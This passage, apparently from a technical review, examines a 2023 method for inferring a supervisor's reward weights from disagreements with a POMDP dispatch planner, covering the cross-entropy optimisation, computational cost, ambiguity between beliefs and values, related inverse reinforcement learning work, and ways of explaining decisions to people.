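L = −max( |Q(b, aₚ; φ̂) − Q(b, aₕ; φ̂)|, 0 )

An absolute value is never negative, so taking the maximum with 0 has no effect. The minus sign then makes U fall as the gap grows, whichever action is ahead. With a positive w, this formula rewards a large gap. The usual penalty for such a constraint is

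L = max( Q(b, aₚ; φ̂) − Q(b, aₕ; φ̂), 0 )

It equals the gap when the planner's action has the higher value and 0 otherwise. The next table compares the formulas in the invented example, with w = 1 and the weight of location 2 fixed at 1.

| Weight of location 1 | Distance from φₚ | Lead of the planner's action | U as printed | U without the minus sign | U with the usual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
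| 2.00 | 1.00 | 80 | −79.00 | 81.00 | 81.00 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 20 | −20.00 | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −10 | −9.50 | 10.50 | 0.50 |

As printed, U keeps falling as the weight of location 1 rises, so it has no minimum. If w is positive but below 1/60, U has its minimum at φₚ, and the method would report no disagreement. Neither outcome matches the result Kraske and colleagues give for the repair problem, which they describe as a point where both actions have the same value. Their program probably used a negative w or a formula without the minus sign.

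Removing the minus sign leaves an absolute value, which penalises any gap, including one in the supervisor's favour. This normally gives the same answer as the usual penalty, because the nearest acceptable weights are on the boundary. The answers differ when the supervisor's action already scores higher under the planner's weights. The usual penalty is then zero, so the weights don't change. The absolute value would change them until the two actions scored the same, attributing the planner's mistake to the supervisor's values.

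The penalty weight w also has to be large enough. In the example, removing each point of the gap takes 1/60 of a unit of distance, so w has to be above 1/60 or leaving the gap open will give the best score. Kraske and colleagues write that w should ideally be set so that the solution satisfies the original constraint, but they give no value. A very large w is risky too, because it multiplies the noise in the action values. If the estimated gap has a standard error of 5, then w = 1 adds errors of about 5 to a score in which the distance is only about a third. Weights close to φₚ can then get the best score because noise made their estimated gap negative, and the estimate will understate the disagreement.

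### The cross-entropy method step by step

Kraske and colleagues minimise U with the *cross-entropy method*. According to *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (2020), Rubinstein and Davidson introduced it to estimate the probabilities of rare events. Cross-entropy is a measure of how poorly one probability distribution stands in for another, and the method repeatedly adjusts a distribution to bring it closer to one concentrated on good solutions. Applied to reward weights, it works as follows:

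1. Draw a set of weight vectors from a probability distribution, usually a Gaussian. A natural choice is to centre it on the planner's weights.
2. Estimate the values of both actions under each vector, and calculate U.
3. Keep the vectors with the lowest U, known as the *elite set*.
4. Fit a new Gaussian to the elite set.
5. Repeat from step 1 until the distribution is very narrow or a set number of rounds is over.

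For an elite set of m vectors x₁, …, xₘ, *Cross-Entropy Method Variants for Optimization* (2020) gives the new mean and covariance as

mean = (1/m) Σ xᵢ

covariance = (1/m) Σ (xᵢ − mean)(xᵢ − mean)ᵀ

The covariance records the spread of each weight and how the weights vary together, for instance whether low weights for location 1 tend to come with high weights for location 2. With five weights it contains 15 distinct numbers, which are hard to estimate well from a small elite set. *CEoptim* (2015), a software package for the R language, uses a simpler version with a separate mean and standard deviation for each variable, and can stop when all the standard deviations fall below a threshold. Kraske and colleagues do not specify which version they used.

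Suppose that only the weight of location 1 varies in the invented example, that U includes the usual penalty with w = 1, and that each round keeps the best three of six samples. The first six samples might be 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.7. The first three score 0.6, 0.4 and 8.2, and the rest score above 26. The new mean is therefore 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.16. The next six samples might be 0.45, 0.55, 0.62, 0.66, 0.7 and 0.8. The best three are 0.55, 0.62 and 0.66, which give a mean of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Further rounds approach the solution at 0.67.

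The standard deviation fell by more than two thirds in the second round, while the mean hardly moved. If the distribution narrows too quickly, the search can stop improving before it reaches the best weights. Many programs reduce this risk by blending each new mean and standard deviation with the previous ones.

Kraske and colleagues restrict every weight to values above 0. A program can do this by discarding any sample with a weight of 0 or below and drawing another. The program also needs a rule for which weights to return at the end. *Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples* (2025) describes a version that returns the best sample from the final elite set, and mentions that other versions return the mean of the final distribution. The mean seems safer for reward weights, since the best sample may have scored highest only because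 of random error in its value estimates.

### Why the method does not use gradients

Many optimisers follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change in the weights lowers U fastest. DESPOT, the tree search that supplies the action values, ordinarily doesn't return their slopes. An optimiser could estimate a slope by changing a weight slightly and searching again, but noise in the search would be larger than the change being measured. In the invented example, lowering φ₁ by 0.01 reduces the gap by 0.6, which an error of 5 in the estimated gap would hide. The slopes also change abruptly where the best continuation changes, and the values can jump if the search is unfinished.

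The cross-entropy method needs only the scores, which is why Kraske and colleagues call it straightforward for this purpose. At first it compares weights that are far apart, so the differences between their scores can exceed the noise. According to the review *Simulation optimization* (2017), the method can handle noisy evaluations, constraints and irrelevant variables. Irrelevant variables are likely in a dispatch problem with many locations, where most of the weights will have little to do with any particular disagreement. The review also notes that the method may need many new samples in every round, and that its performance is unclear when each sample takes a lot of computation.

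### How many searches one estimate takes

Each sample takes a lot of computation because it requires planning. Kraske and colleagues do not report how many samples they used. The 2025 paper on model predictive control gives the best 10 out of 100 as an example of an elite set. If the procedure draws 100 samples per round and runs for, as an illustration, ten rounds, it has to value both actions under 1,000 sets of weights. That takes 1,000 searches if one search gives a usable value for each action, or 2,000 if the planner searches below each action separately.

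The estimate would take 17 or 33 minutes at one second per search, the planning time in most of Ye and colleagues' tests of DESPOT. Using a tenth of a second per search would cut this to about 1.7 or 3.3 minutes but make the values noisier. The samples within a round do not depend on one another, so 100 processors could evaluate them in parallel and finish ten rounds of one-second searches in 10 to 20 seconds. A smaller run of 30 samples and five rounds would need 150 or 300 searches.

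Kraske and colleagues want to clear up misunderstandings before the user approves a decision, "ideally in real time". Whether the method is fast enough depends on these settings and on how long the user can wait. A dispatcher scheduling tomorrow's repairs might accept a delay of several minutes, but an operator assigning sensors to moving targets, another intended application, probably could not.

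### Saving searches by storing feature sums

Most of these searches repeat work. If the planner records how much of each feature it expects to collect, and not only the total reward, it can recalculate the value of the same plan under new weights with a few multiplications. Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg use this separation in their 2024 work on a search-and-rescue robot, though to compare routes and not to estimate weights. They calculate the feature expectation of a policy π step by step, in the same way as its value:

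μ(b) = β(b, π(b)) + γ E[ μ(b′) ]

where β(b, a) is the average of the features over the states in belief b, and b′ is the next belief. In one of their case studies, the robot earns 500 for finding a hidden target and 3 for visiting a location of interest. A person proposes a route that passes through that location. The feature expectations below come from the case study, and the values are these numbers multiplied by the rewards.

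| Plan | Location of interest | Target | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's policy | 0.036 | 0.731 | 365.6 |
| Person's route | 0.684 | 0.296 | 150.1 |

Finding the rewards at which the two plans would be equally good requires no further planning. If only the reward for the location changed, it would have to rise from 3 to 336. Such a large increase makes a different explanation seem more plausible, for example that the person misjudged where the target was likely to be.

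The shortcut is exact only while both plans stay the same. If the location of interest were worth 336, the robot would plan a different route. The planner could handle this by alternating between two steps. First, it would search below both actions and store their feature expectations. Second, it would find the nearest weights at which the best stored plan for the supervisor's action matches the best stored plan for its own. It would then search again at those weights, add any better plans to the store, and recalculate the weights. The second step is a small linear program, which a computer can solve in a fraction of a second.

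The earlier example with continuations A and B shows how this would work. Under the original weights, the planner finds continuation B for the supervisor's action (2, 1) and calculates that the two actions tie when the weight of location 1 is 0.5. A new search at 0.5 finds continuation A, which raises the value of (2, 1) from −220 to −200. With both continuations stored, the nearest tie is at 0.75. A search there finds no better continuation, so the procedure stops after three rounds and six searches.

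Real searches are noisy and may miss the best continuation. The procedure could overlook an answer closer to the planner's weights if that answer depends on a continuation that none of the searches has found. A few extra searches between φₚ and the proposed answer would reduce this risk, and the total number of searches would still be far below 1,000. Stored feature expectations would also provide the missing gradient, because the slope of an action's value with respect to a weight is the expected amount of that feature under the best continuation. The 2023 paper does not mention storing them.

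### The estimate in the repair problem

Kraske and colleagues demonstrate their method on the disagreement at timestep 5, where the planner chooses (1, 1). They suppose that a user wants the repairpeople spread more evenly and proposes (2, 1). The method returns

φ̂ = [0.680, 1.007, 1.000, 0.999, 1.000]

Multiplying these weights by the amounts in the reward function shows what they mean in money.

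| Feature | Estimated weight | Planner's amount | Amount under the estimated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty at location 1 | 0.680 | 250 | 170.0 |
| Penalty at location 2 | 1.007 | 125 | 125.9 |
| Penalty at location 3 | 1.000 | 125 | 125.0 |
| Wage of repairperson 1 | 0.999 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Wage of repairperson 2 | 1.000 | 4 | 4.0 |

The estimate differs from the planner's weights by an L1 distance of 0.328, of which location 1 accounts for 0.320. The tiny changes to location 2 and the first wage probably come from random sampling. Kraske and colleagues ignore them in their example explanation and round location 1's 0.680 up, writing "You seem to value the penalty at Location 1 at 70%" of the algorithm's figure.

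They present this as one way to remind the user that location 1 has a higher penalty than the others. But the estimated user already assigns location 1 the largest penalty, 170 compared with about 126 for location 2. A user who had completely forgotten the higher penalty would treat all three locations alike, which corresponds to a weight of 0.5. The estimate stops at 0.68 because that is enough of a change to make the two dispatches equally good.

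The published result does not give the value of either action at the original or the estimated weights, so a reader cannot check how much higher the planner's action was valued or whether the estimate satisfies the constraint. The simulation continued with the planner's choice and shows a penalty of 125 at each of timesteps 7, 8 and 9. Given their size, these penalties must have come from location 2 or 3, and there were none at location 1. Over the whole run, the firm paid 375 in penalties and 89 in wages. This one run cannot show whether somebody should have gone to location 2, because nobody simulated that alternative and the planner had to choose before the outcome of the repairs was known.

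After giving the explanation, the system could ask whether it was useful and let the user propose another action, which would start a new round of estimation. Kraske and colleagues describe this loop but do not demonstrate it.

### How well the method has been tested

The user in the demonstration is hypothetical. Kraske and colleagues chose the alternative action themselves, so there are no true weights to compare with the estimate. They report no measure of accuracy, no computing time and no results from people. They call the example a proof of concept that needs more thorough evaluation. They note that existing inverse reinforcement learning methods for POMDPs could in principle estimate the weights, but they had not yet compared their method with these.

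Researchers could gather some of the missing evidence without human participants. They could give a simulated supervisor known weights, let it choose an action and check how close the estimate comes to those weights. They could also test whether the estimated weights predict the simulated supervisor's next choice, which is arguably more useful to a planner than matching the weights exactly. Repeating the estimate with different random samples would show how much it varies. In the published example, it is unclear whether a second run would also return 0.68 for location 1 or something nearer to 0.6 or 0.8.

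There is little sign that the authors later ran such tests. Their 2024 paper on search and rescue has two simulated case studies with no human participants, and it does not test the 2023 estimator. Sunberg's *Curriculum Vitae*, which lists publications up to 2024, includes the 2023 paper but no later evaluation of it. His research group at the University of Colorado Boulder, ADCL, had announced the acceptance of both papers on its website by the end of February 2024, but no user study.

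## Why one disagreement does not settle what the person values

Kraske and colleagues acknowledge that many different weights can lead to the same action, and that their estimate can be poor when the person's real weights are far from the planner's. The system can give the supervisor a definite answer by choosing the weights nearest the planner's, but it can name the wrong item or mistake a difference in beliefs for a difference in values.

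### Why the explanation usually names one item

Suppose that the continuation after each action is fixed, so that each action has a single feature expectation. Let d be the feature expectation of the planner's action minus that of the supervisor's, and let g = φₚ · d be the planner's lead under its own weights. A change Δ in the weights turns this lead into g + Δ · d, so the two actions tie when Δ · d = −g. Changing weight i by one unit moves the lead by |dᵢ|, which we can call the *leverage* of that weight. A change can never move the lead by more than its L1 size times the largest leverage:

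g = |Δ · d| ≤ ‖Δ‖₁ · max |dᵢ|

The L1 distance is therefore at least g / max |dᵢ|. If one weight has a larger |dᵢ| than any other, the distance reaches this minimum only when the whole change is made to that weight. The estimate would then change only one weight, even if the supervisor disagreed with the planner about all five.

There are exceptions. If two weights tie for the most leverage, any way of splitting the change between them is equally short. If a weight reaches zero before the gap closes, the weight with the next most leverage has to change too. And if the new weights lead the planner to a different continuation, the leverages also change.

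The method can identify the wrong item as the source of a disagreement. Suppose a robot gives two kinds of loss equal weights of (1, 1). Its action has feature sums of (−20, −60), and the person's alternative has (−50, −40). The robot's action scores 10 higher, with a leverage of 30 for item 1 and 20 for item 2. These figures are half those in the earlier example with two locations, so the method again returns (0.67, 1). If the person's real weights are (1, 2), they value their own action at −130 and the robot's at −140, so their proposal makes sense. The explanation they receive is that they undervalue item 1, but they agree with the robot about item 1 and overvalue item 2 by the robot's standards.

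In the repair problem, this favours changing the penalty weights over the wage weights, because the wages are so much smaller than the penalties. Suppose the planner recommends (1, 1), and the second person's visit would save an expected 20 in penalties at location 1 for a wage of 4. The supervisor proposes (1, 0), keeping repairperson 2 at home, because that person is on overtime and actually costs five times as much. Under the planner's weights, (1, 1) is better by 16. Raising the second wage's weight from 1 to 5 would close the gap at a distance of 4, but lowering location 1's weight from 1 to 0.2 would close it at a distance of only 0.8. The supervisor would therefore hear that they value location 1 at 20% of the planner's figure, and would hear nothing about wages.

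A proposal can also be worse than the planner's action on every feature. No positive weights can justify such a proposal, so the estimated weights are zero for every feature on which the two actions differ. The supervisor may instead expect the proposal to have different results, which is a more plausible explanation than the indifference implied by the zero weights.

### Why the scale of the weights is arbitrary

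Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every action value by that number, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. The estimate (0.67, 1) therefore expresses the same preferences as (1, 1.5), which is 1.5 times as large. Atrash and Pineau (2009), in *A Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Approach for Customizing Human-Robot Interfaces*, use this freedom to rescale all rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Kraske and colleagues do not fix a scale, so their distance measure determines it. In the two-item example, each of the following rules gives a different message.

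| What the method minimises | Estimated weights | What the person would hear |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes (L1) | (0.67, 1.00) | You value item 1 at 67% |
| Straight-line distance | (0.77, 1.15) | You value item 1 at 77% and item 2 at 115% |
| Largest single change | (0.80, 1.20) | You value item 1 at 80% and item 2 at 120% |
| Change in item 2 only | (1.00, 1.50) | You value item 2 at 150% |

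All four estimates have the ratio 2 to 3, so they predict the same choices. With only two items, "you undervalue item 1" and "you overvalue item 2" describe the same preference, so no choice between the items could show which is right.

A third item can distinguish the two sets of weights. Suppose that wages also matter, that both sides give them a weight of 1, and that the person is offered a dispatch that costs 12 more in wages but reduces the losses on item 2 by 10. Someone with weights (0.67, 1) for the first two items would decline, because the reduction is worth only 10 to them. Someone with weights (1, 1.5) would value it at 15 and accept. In a problem with several items, the distance measure can therefore affect which decisions the selected weights predict, as well as the wording of the explanation.

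In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, Choi and Kim (2011) mention a further ambiguity, reward shaping, which changes the rewards without changing the best policy. A method restricted to five known features mostly avoids this problem because its five weights can rarely reproduce such a change.

### How a difference in belief looks like a difference in values

Location 2 was certainly working a moment ago and now reads "mechanical". By Bayes' rule, the planner calculates a 56% chance that it has some fault, while a supervisor who takes the report at face value puts the chance at 100%. If a fault left alone leads to a penalty of 125, and we count only the next repair, a successful repair avoids an expected penalty of 125 by the supervisor's estimate and 70 by the planner's. The estimates differ even though both sides agree on the size of the penalty. The planner's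 belief would produce the supervisor's figure only if location 2 had a weight of 1/0.5625 = 1.78.

The apparent weight also depends on the reading. After a second "mechanical" reading, the planner's probability of a fault is 89%, and the weight needed to match the supervisor falls to 1.12. If the first reading had been "ok", the planner's probability of a fault would still have been 6%, but the supervisor would have seen no reason to send anybody, which corresponds to a weight of 0. The same person appears to care a lot about location 2 or not at all, depending on the reading, although their values never change. A real difference in weights would stay the same from one reading to the next.

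One alternative is to infer values and beliefs together. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* does this for an observer who watches somebody act and infers both their goal and the history of their beliefs. For a single choice a, with weights in place of a goal, the corresponding formula is

P(φ, b | a) ∝ P(φ) P(b) P(a | b, φ)

if the weights and the belief are independent beforehand. The last factor is the probability that a person with belief b and weights φ would choose a. In the one-step example, it is the same for a supervisor who is certain of the fault and has a weight of 1 as for one who gives it 56% and has a weight of 1.78. The choice cannot separate them, so the answer depends entirely on which was more plausible beforehand. In its own calculations, *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) avoids the problem by assuming that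 the person knows the true state. A dispatcher's software could simply ask the supervisor how likely a fault is.

### Wrong dynamics and limited foresight

Mistaken beliefs about what a repair will achieve have a similar effect, such as the supervisor's belief that repairperson 2 never fails. Suppose that location 1 has a mechanical fault and will incur its penalty of 250 unless somebody repairs it now. If both people go and their attempts are independent, the probability of failure falls from 0.1 with repairperson 2 alone to 0.02, so sending repairperson 1 as well saves an expected 20. Suppose repairperson 1 would save only 15 at location 2. The planner sends both to location 1, but the supervisor proposes (2, 1), which sends repairperson 1 to location 2. The method then lowers location 1's weight to 0.75, which makes the two savings equal (0.75 × 20 = 15), when the supervisor needed to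 be told that repairperson 2 fails one time in ten.

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, show that this kind of error can reverse the inferred preferences. Their method, GeReL, asks a person to rate a robot's behaviour and infers both the person's reward weights and their beliefs about the robot's dynamics. It assumes people rate behaviour higher the closer it is to what they would expect from a robot that shared their goals and worked as they imagine. In a simulation on a 49-cell grid, the simulated person wrongly believed either that "up" and "down" were swapped or that all four directions were rotated. The table gives the distance between the learned rewards and the true ones, so lower is better.

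| Method | Learns the person's view of the dynamics? | Up and down swapped | Directions rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | Yes | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| Variant of an earlier joint method, SERD | Yes | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| GeReL with the true dynamics held fixed | No | 26.7 | 24.0 |
| Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning | No | 23.3 | 28.0 |

In the swapped case, the two methods that used the true dynamics converged on rewards opposite to the person's. These misconceptions are extreme, but Gong and Zhang found the same kind of reversal in a small online study of a robot that fetches coffee. People who saw a humanoid robot thought it more likely to spill coffee while holding an umbrella than people who saw a wheeled one, although in the simulation the wheeled robot was more likely to spill. They also cared more about the robot getting wet. GeReL recovered both differences, while the version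 with fixed dynamics inferred the opposite preference. There were only 12 valid responses per robot, so the result concerns the difference between the two groups and is little evidence of accuracy for any one person.

GeReL learns a separate probability distribution for every combination of state and action. The grid needs 196 of them, but the repair problem would need about two trillion. A dispatch system would have to learn a few quantities instead, such as each repairperson's success rates. Learning more about the person also leaves more ways to explain the same behaviour, and Gong and Zhang concede that this makes the ambiguity worse. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that one cannot infer an irrational person's preferences without assumptions about how that person makes decisions. Gong and Zhang reply that this result applies when the decision process is unknown. If one assumes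 that people plan well within their own model, their choices narrow down both the rewards and the dynamics, though not to a single answer.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, reduce the ambiguity by starting with tasks whose rewards are known. They use people's mistakes on these tasks to infer what those people believe about the dynamics, and only then infer unknown rewards. A dispatch system could do something similar with practice cases in which all the penalties are equal and the supervisor knows it. It would need this training period before it could explain anything.

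The strongest evidence that real people's feedback depends on their beliefs about dynamics comes from a randomised trial with 211 participants. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) asked people to help plan a character's route to a cookie past holes in the ground. Everyone had the same goal, but some read that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery. Participants compared routes, corrected them, or placed obstacles to make the character replan, without ever seeing a route carried out. People who thought slipping was more likely favoured safer routes. By changing perceived risk, the instructions shifted feedback by 0.59 standard deviations on grassy maps and 0.33 on icy ones, with no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback.

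Correcting a planned route is close to what the dispatcher's supervisor does, so asking for a different kind of feedback would probably not remove the problem. But the measured change in perceived risk explained only part of the instructions' effect on feedback, and less than half of it on the icy maps. Shaheen and colleagues did not fit a reward function to the feedback, so the trial shows that the signal is mixed but does not measure how wrong an inferred weight would be.

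Limited foresight can also look like a difference in values. Suppose the planner uses a discount factor of 0.95 and the supervisor plans as if it were 0.5. A penalty of 250 due in three timesteps counts as 214 for the planner and 31 for the supervisor, so the supervisor appears to give it only 0.15 times the planner's weight. If the penalty were due at the next timestep, the apparent weight would be 0.53. Telling the supervisor that they undervalue the penalty would not help, because they aren't looking that far ahead.

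*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) tests both kinds of error in simulation. Some of the simulated people underestimate how often their moves go astray, and others use too low a discount factor. The error in the inferred rewards grows with the difference between the biased person's behaviour and the behaviour the inference method predicts, so a misconception that hardly changes what somebody does causes only a small error. This is reassuring for a method that observes a person over a long period, including the occasions when they agree with the planner. The 2023 method runs only after a disagreement, so any misconception that triggers it has already changed the person's choice.

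### Asking several questions

In the two-item example, the person's first proposal shows that the ratio of their first weight to their second is at most 0.67. A second question could ask them to choose between two actions that are equally good at a ratio of 0.33, and the answer would halve the remaining range. After four such questions, the range would be 0.04 wide. This assumes that the person never makes a mistake and that the planner can invent a suitable choice each time. Five weights have four independent ratios, so estimating them would take several times as many questions.

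The questions should also come from varied situations. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that observing behaviour in environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities (linearly independent transition matrices) can guarantee that the inferred rewards transfer to new environments, even if the rewards are not fully identified. For a dispatcher, this could mean asking in both summer and winter, if faults develop at different rates in the two seasons. Varying the readings and the time until a penalty would also help, because an apparent weight that changes with either probably reflects a belief or a planning habit.

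Asking people what they value can also change their answers. Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2021), in *Not all users are the same*, note that learning a new model for every user may take a lot of input, and that the interaction could shift the user's model. The problem is greater in the loop that Kraske and colleagues propose, where the system explains itself after each proposal. If the first explanation works, the supervisor's weights have changed, and the first proposal is no longer evidence of what they are now. The system would have to ask all its questions before explaining anything, or discard the earlier answers.

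### Keeping a probability for each possible set of weights

Instead of a single estimate, the system could keep a probability distribution over the person's weights. Return to the two-item example and suppose there are only three possibilities. Before the disagreement, the robot gives a 70% chance that the person shares its weights of (1, 1), and 15% each to (0.5, 1) and (1, 2). Assume also that people usually choose the better action but sometimes slip, with

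P(person's action) = 1 / (1 + exp(lead / 10))

where the lead is the advantage of the robot's action under the person's weights.

| Person's weights | Lead of the robot's action | Chance of the proposal | Probability after one disagreement | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 10 | 0.27 | 48% | 27% |
| (0.5, 1) | −5 | 0.62 | 24% | 31% |
| (1, 2) | −10 | 0.73 | 28% | 42% |

After one disagreement, the most likely single possibility is still that the person shares the robot's weights and made a slip. Under the 2023 method, the robot would already have told them that they undervalue item 1. The final column assumes that the second disagreement is over an equivalent choice and that the chance of a slip is independent. Somebody with a fixed misconception would repeat the proposal for the same reason, so counting it twice would make the system overconfident. The slip model also distinguishes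 between (0.5, 1) and (1, 2), although they express the same preferences, because larger weights imply more consistent choices in the model.

In a second paper, on Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, Choi and Kim (2011) show that most earlier methods amount to choosing the most probable reward function under some prior. The L1 method is a special case, with a prior whose probability falls exponentially with the total change from the planner's weights. This prior makes it relatively likely that people differ from the planner a lot on one item and hardly at all on the others. Nobody has checked whether supervisors differ from the planner in this way.

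Atrash and Pineau built a learning system of this kind for a voice-controlled wheelchair. It samples 20 possible reward functions from a distribution, computes a policy for each, and asks an "oracle", normally the user, for the right action. It then updates the distribution using the reward functions whose policies agree with the answer, and every 1,000 steps it replaces the three least likely ones. Seven people supplied the data, 263 spoken phrases, but in the learning experiments the oracle was another POMDP with known rewards. The system learned only how to balance the penalties for different clarifying questions. Agreement with the oracle improved over 50,000 iterations but stayed below about 160 actions in 1,000, which Atrash and Pineau attribute partly to the small data set. They also assume that the oracle and the wheelchair share the same belief about the state, so a misread report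 would still affect the learned rewards.

A planner can also weigh the value of a question against the trouble of asking. Doshi, Pineau and Roy (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning with Limited Reinforcement*, treat the unknown parameters of a POMDP as extra hidden state and combine this with queries about the model. The dispatcher could use this approach to infer the supervisor's weights along with the faults, but its planner would have to search over both, and searching over the faults alone already takes a lot of computation.

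### Inverse reinforcement learning for POMDPs

A firm may have a record of how its supervisor dispatched people before it bought the software. The software could apply inverse reinforcement learning to that record without asking the supervisor any questions. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) distinguishes two difficulties. The learner may see only part of the demonstration, or the demonstrator may see only part of the world. The second difficulty applies here, because the supervisor dispatched people without observing the faults.

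Choi and Kim study two versions of the problem. In one, they have the expert's complete policy as a *finite state controller*, a diagram in which each node specifies an action and arrows show which node to move to after each observation. They look for rewards under which no other policy would do better. A POMDP has infinitely many policies and beliefs, so they compare the expert's policy with a limited set of alternatives, at a sample of the beliefs the expert can reach.

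The amount of computation depends heavily on which alternatives are considered. In the paper's small example, with two nodes, two actions and two observations, the simplest approach requires 16 alternative policies, a second approach requires 8 new nodes, and the most efficient requires 4. The paper's formulas imply far larger differences for the repair problem. With 64 possible status reports and a 16-node controller, one node for each dispatch, the second approach would generate about 10⁷⁸ nodes and the most efficient at most 16,384.

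Many reward functions still pass these tests, including one that is zero everywhere. Choi and Kim choose the function that maximises the total advantage of the expert's policy minus an L1 penalty, which favours rewards with many zeros. The penalty resembles the one in the 2023 method, but it pulls the rewards towards zero instead of towards the planner's weights. In both cases, the answer is simple because the designer prefers simple answers, not because of the person's behaviour.

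The second version needs only a record of actions and observations. It alternates between finding weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far and solving the POMDP again under those weights. Solving it repeatedly takes a lot of computation, and a short record gives a poor estimate of the expert's feature expectations. Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023) identify the same two obstacles in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*. They reduce the need for data by adding task requirements written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen always or eventually. A dispatch firm might require that no fault at location 1 ever lasts three timesteps. The algorithm can then reject weights that would lead to breaches, even if the demonstrations alone would allow them. However, somebody has to know these requirements in advance, and the optimisation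 problem remains non-convex, so a solver may stop at a suboptimal answer.

More data would not correct a mistaken model of the person. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021), an earlier version of this work, states that the algorithm must be given the transition and observation functions. If the supervisor has used the wrong probabilities for years, a long record will make the estimated weights more precise, but they will still be wrong.

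*Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) presents a method that learns rewards for a planning agent from sequences of states alone, for use when the expert's actions are hard to observe. The method uses the states that the agent perceives, because using the full history of observations would quickly become intractable. The dispatcher has the opposite kind of data, since it knows only the supervisor's action for certain.

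*Inverse rational control* could be faster. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes the method as first building a map from a continuous range of reward functions to their optimal policies, then using the map to estimate a person's rewards. A firm could build the map overnight and answer a supervisor's challenge quickly the next day. But the method explains suboptimal decisions by assuming that the person is optimising a different reward function. Without a model of the supervisor's beliefs, it would attribute a decision based on a misread fault report to a preference for location 2.

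## Choosing what to tell the person

After estimating the supervisor's weights, the planner must choose what to tell the supervisor. Kraske and colleagues proposed in 2023 a message that states a difference in one weight. A planner could instead compare the expected results of the two dispatches, describe in words the situations that carry a bad reward, or show what it would do in other situations.

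| Message | What the system needs | What it computes | What the person receives | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in weights | The person's preferred action | Action values under many sets of weights | One sentence about one weight | It names the wrong item or doesn't help the person predict later decisions |
| Contrast of outcomes | The person's alternative plan | Feature expectations of two plans | The expected amount of each feature under both plans | It treats the person's plan unfairly |
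| Description of a region | An estimate of the person's rewards and a stock of phrases | The cheapest phrases that cover the region | A warning about part of the world | The warning is not quite true |
| Demonstrations | A model of how people learn from examples | The most informative examples | Several examples of the planner's behaviour | The person draws the wrong general rule |

### Stating a difference in weights

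In the repair problem, the explanation Kraske and colleagues would give is that the supervisor seems to value the penalty at location 1 at 70% of the planner's figure. It doesn't include the amount of that penalty or the amounts for the other locations. A supervisor who has never put a number on a late repair cannot tell from this what to change.

A supervisor who does think in numbers may still adjust their weight too little. The two dispatches tie at the estimated weight of 0.68, so the supervisor's real weight could be well below that. If it is 0.5, and the supervisor believes the message and scales their penalty up from 70% to 100%, their weight rises to 0.71, barely enough to make them prefer the planner's dispatch. They would approve this decision but might well object to the next one. The planner could avoid the problem by stating its own amounts, for example that the penalty for a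 late repair is 250 at location 1 and 125 elsewhere. It would then need the estimate only to decide which weight to mention.

A person also cannot predict what the planner will do from the weights alone. Suppose locations 1 and 2 both have mechanical faults, both customers are at home, and each fault will incur its penalty unless somebody repairs it now. If both repairpeople go to location 1, there is a 2% chance of the 250 penalty there and the 125 penalty at location 2 is certain, so the expected penalty is 130. If repairperson 1 goes to location 2 instead, the expected penalty is 25 at each location, or 50 in total, for the same wages. A good planner would therefore split the team, even though the penalty at location 1 is twice as large. It would send both people to location 1 only under other conditions, such as the customer at location 2 being out or the fault there being able to wait.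 The 70% message does not include these conditions.

In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) argue that people can find it hard to work out the best behaviour from a numerical reward function. They expect this to be hardest when there are many features or when a feature is hard to define, such as aggressiveness in driving. They cite a study by Sukkerd and colleagues which suggests that people understand a policy better when demonstrations accompany the numbers. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that numerical rewards overwhelmed people when the policy and environment were complex.

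### Contrasting the outcomes of two plans

The search-and-rescue method of Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg does this calculation for the person. It reports the feature expectations of the robot's policy and of the person's alternative side by side. The person can then consider how often each plan reaches a goal separately from how much that goal counts.

In the first case study, the robot searches a grid for a target that could be in any cell, and it can visit a location of interest along the way. It receives a noisy reading when the target is within one cell and a perfect one when it is in the target's cell. The robot eventually finds the target in a corner. The person, who now knows where the target was, asks why the robot didn't go straight up to the location of interest and then across to the target.

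In hindsight, the person's route was better, as it would have earned a discounted total of 334, compared with the robot's 270. These totals fit a discount factor of 0.95, with the target reached after 8 moves on the person's route and 12 on the robot's. But the robot had to choose before it knew where the target was. The earlier table shows that the robot's policy does better over all possible positions, with a feature expectation for the target of 0.731, compared with 0.296 for the person's, and a value of about 366, compared with 150.

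The explanation therefore has to describe what the robot knew at the time, or the person will judge the decision by its outcome. This is a problem for explanations that cover only observed behaviour, which Sreedharan and colleagues proposed to spare people unnecessary detail. The robot chose its route because the target might have been in many other places, and the person never saw the robot deal with those possibilities. A supervisor who asks afterwards about the penalties at timesteps 7 to 9 already knows the outcome, unlike one who approves dispatches in advance.

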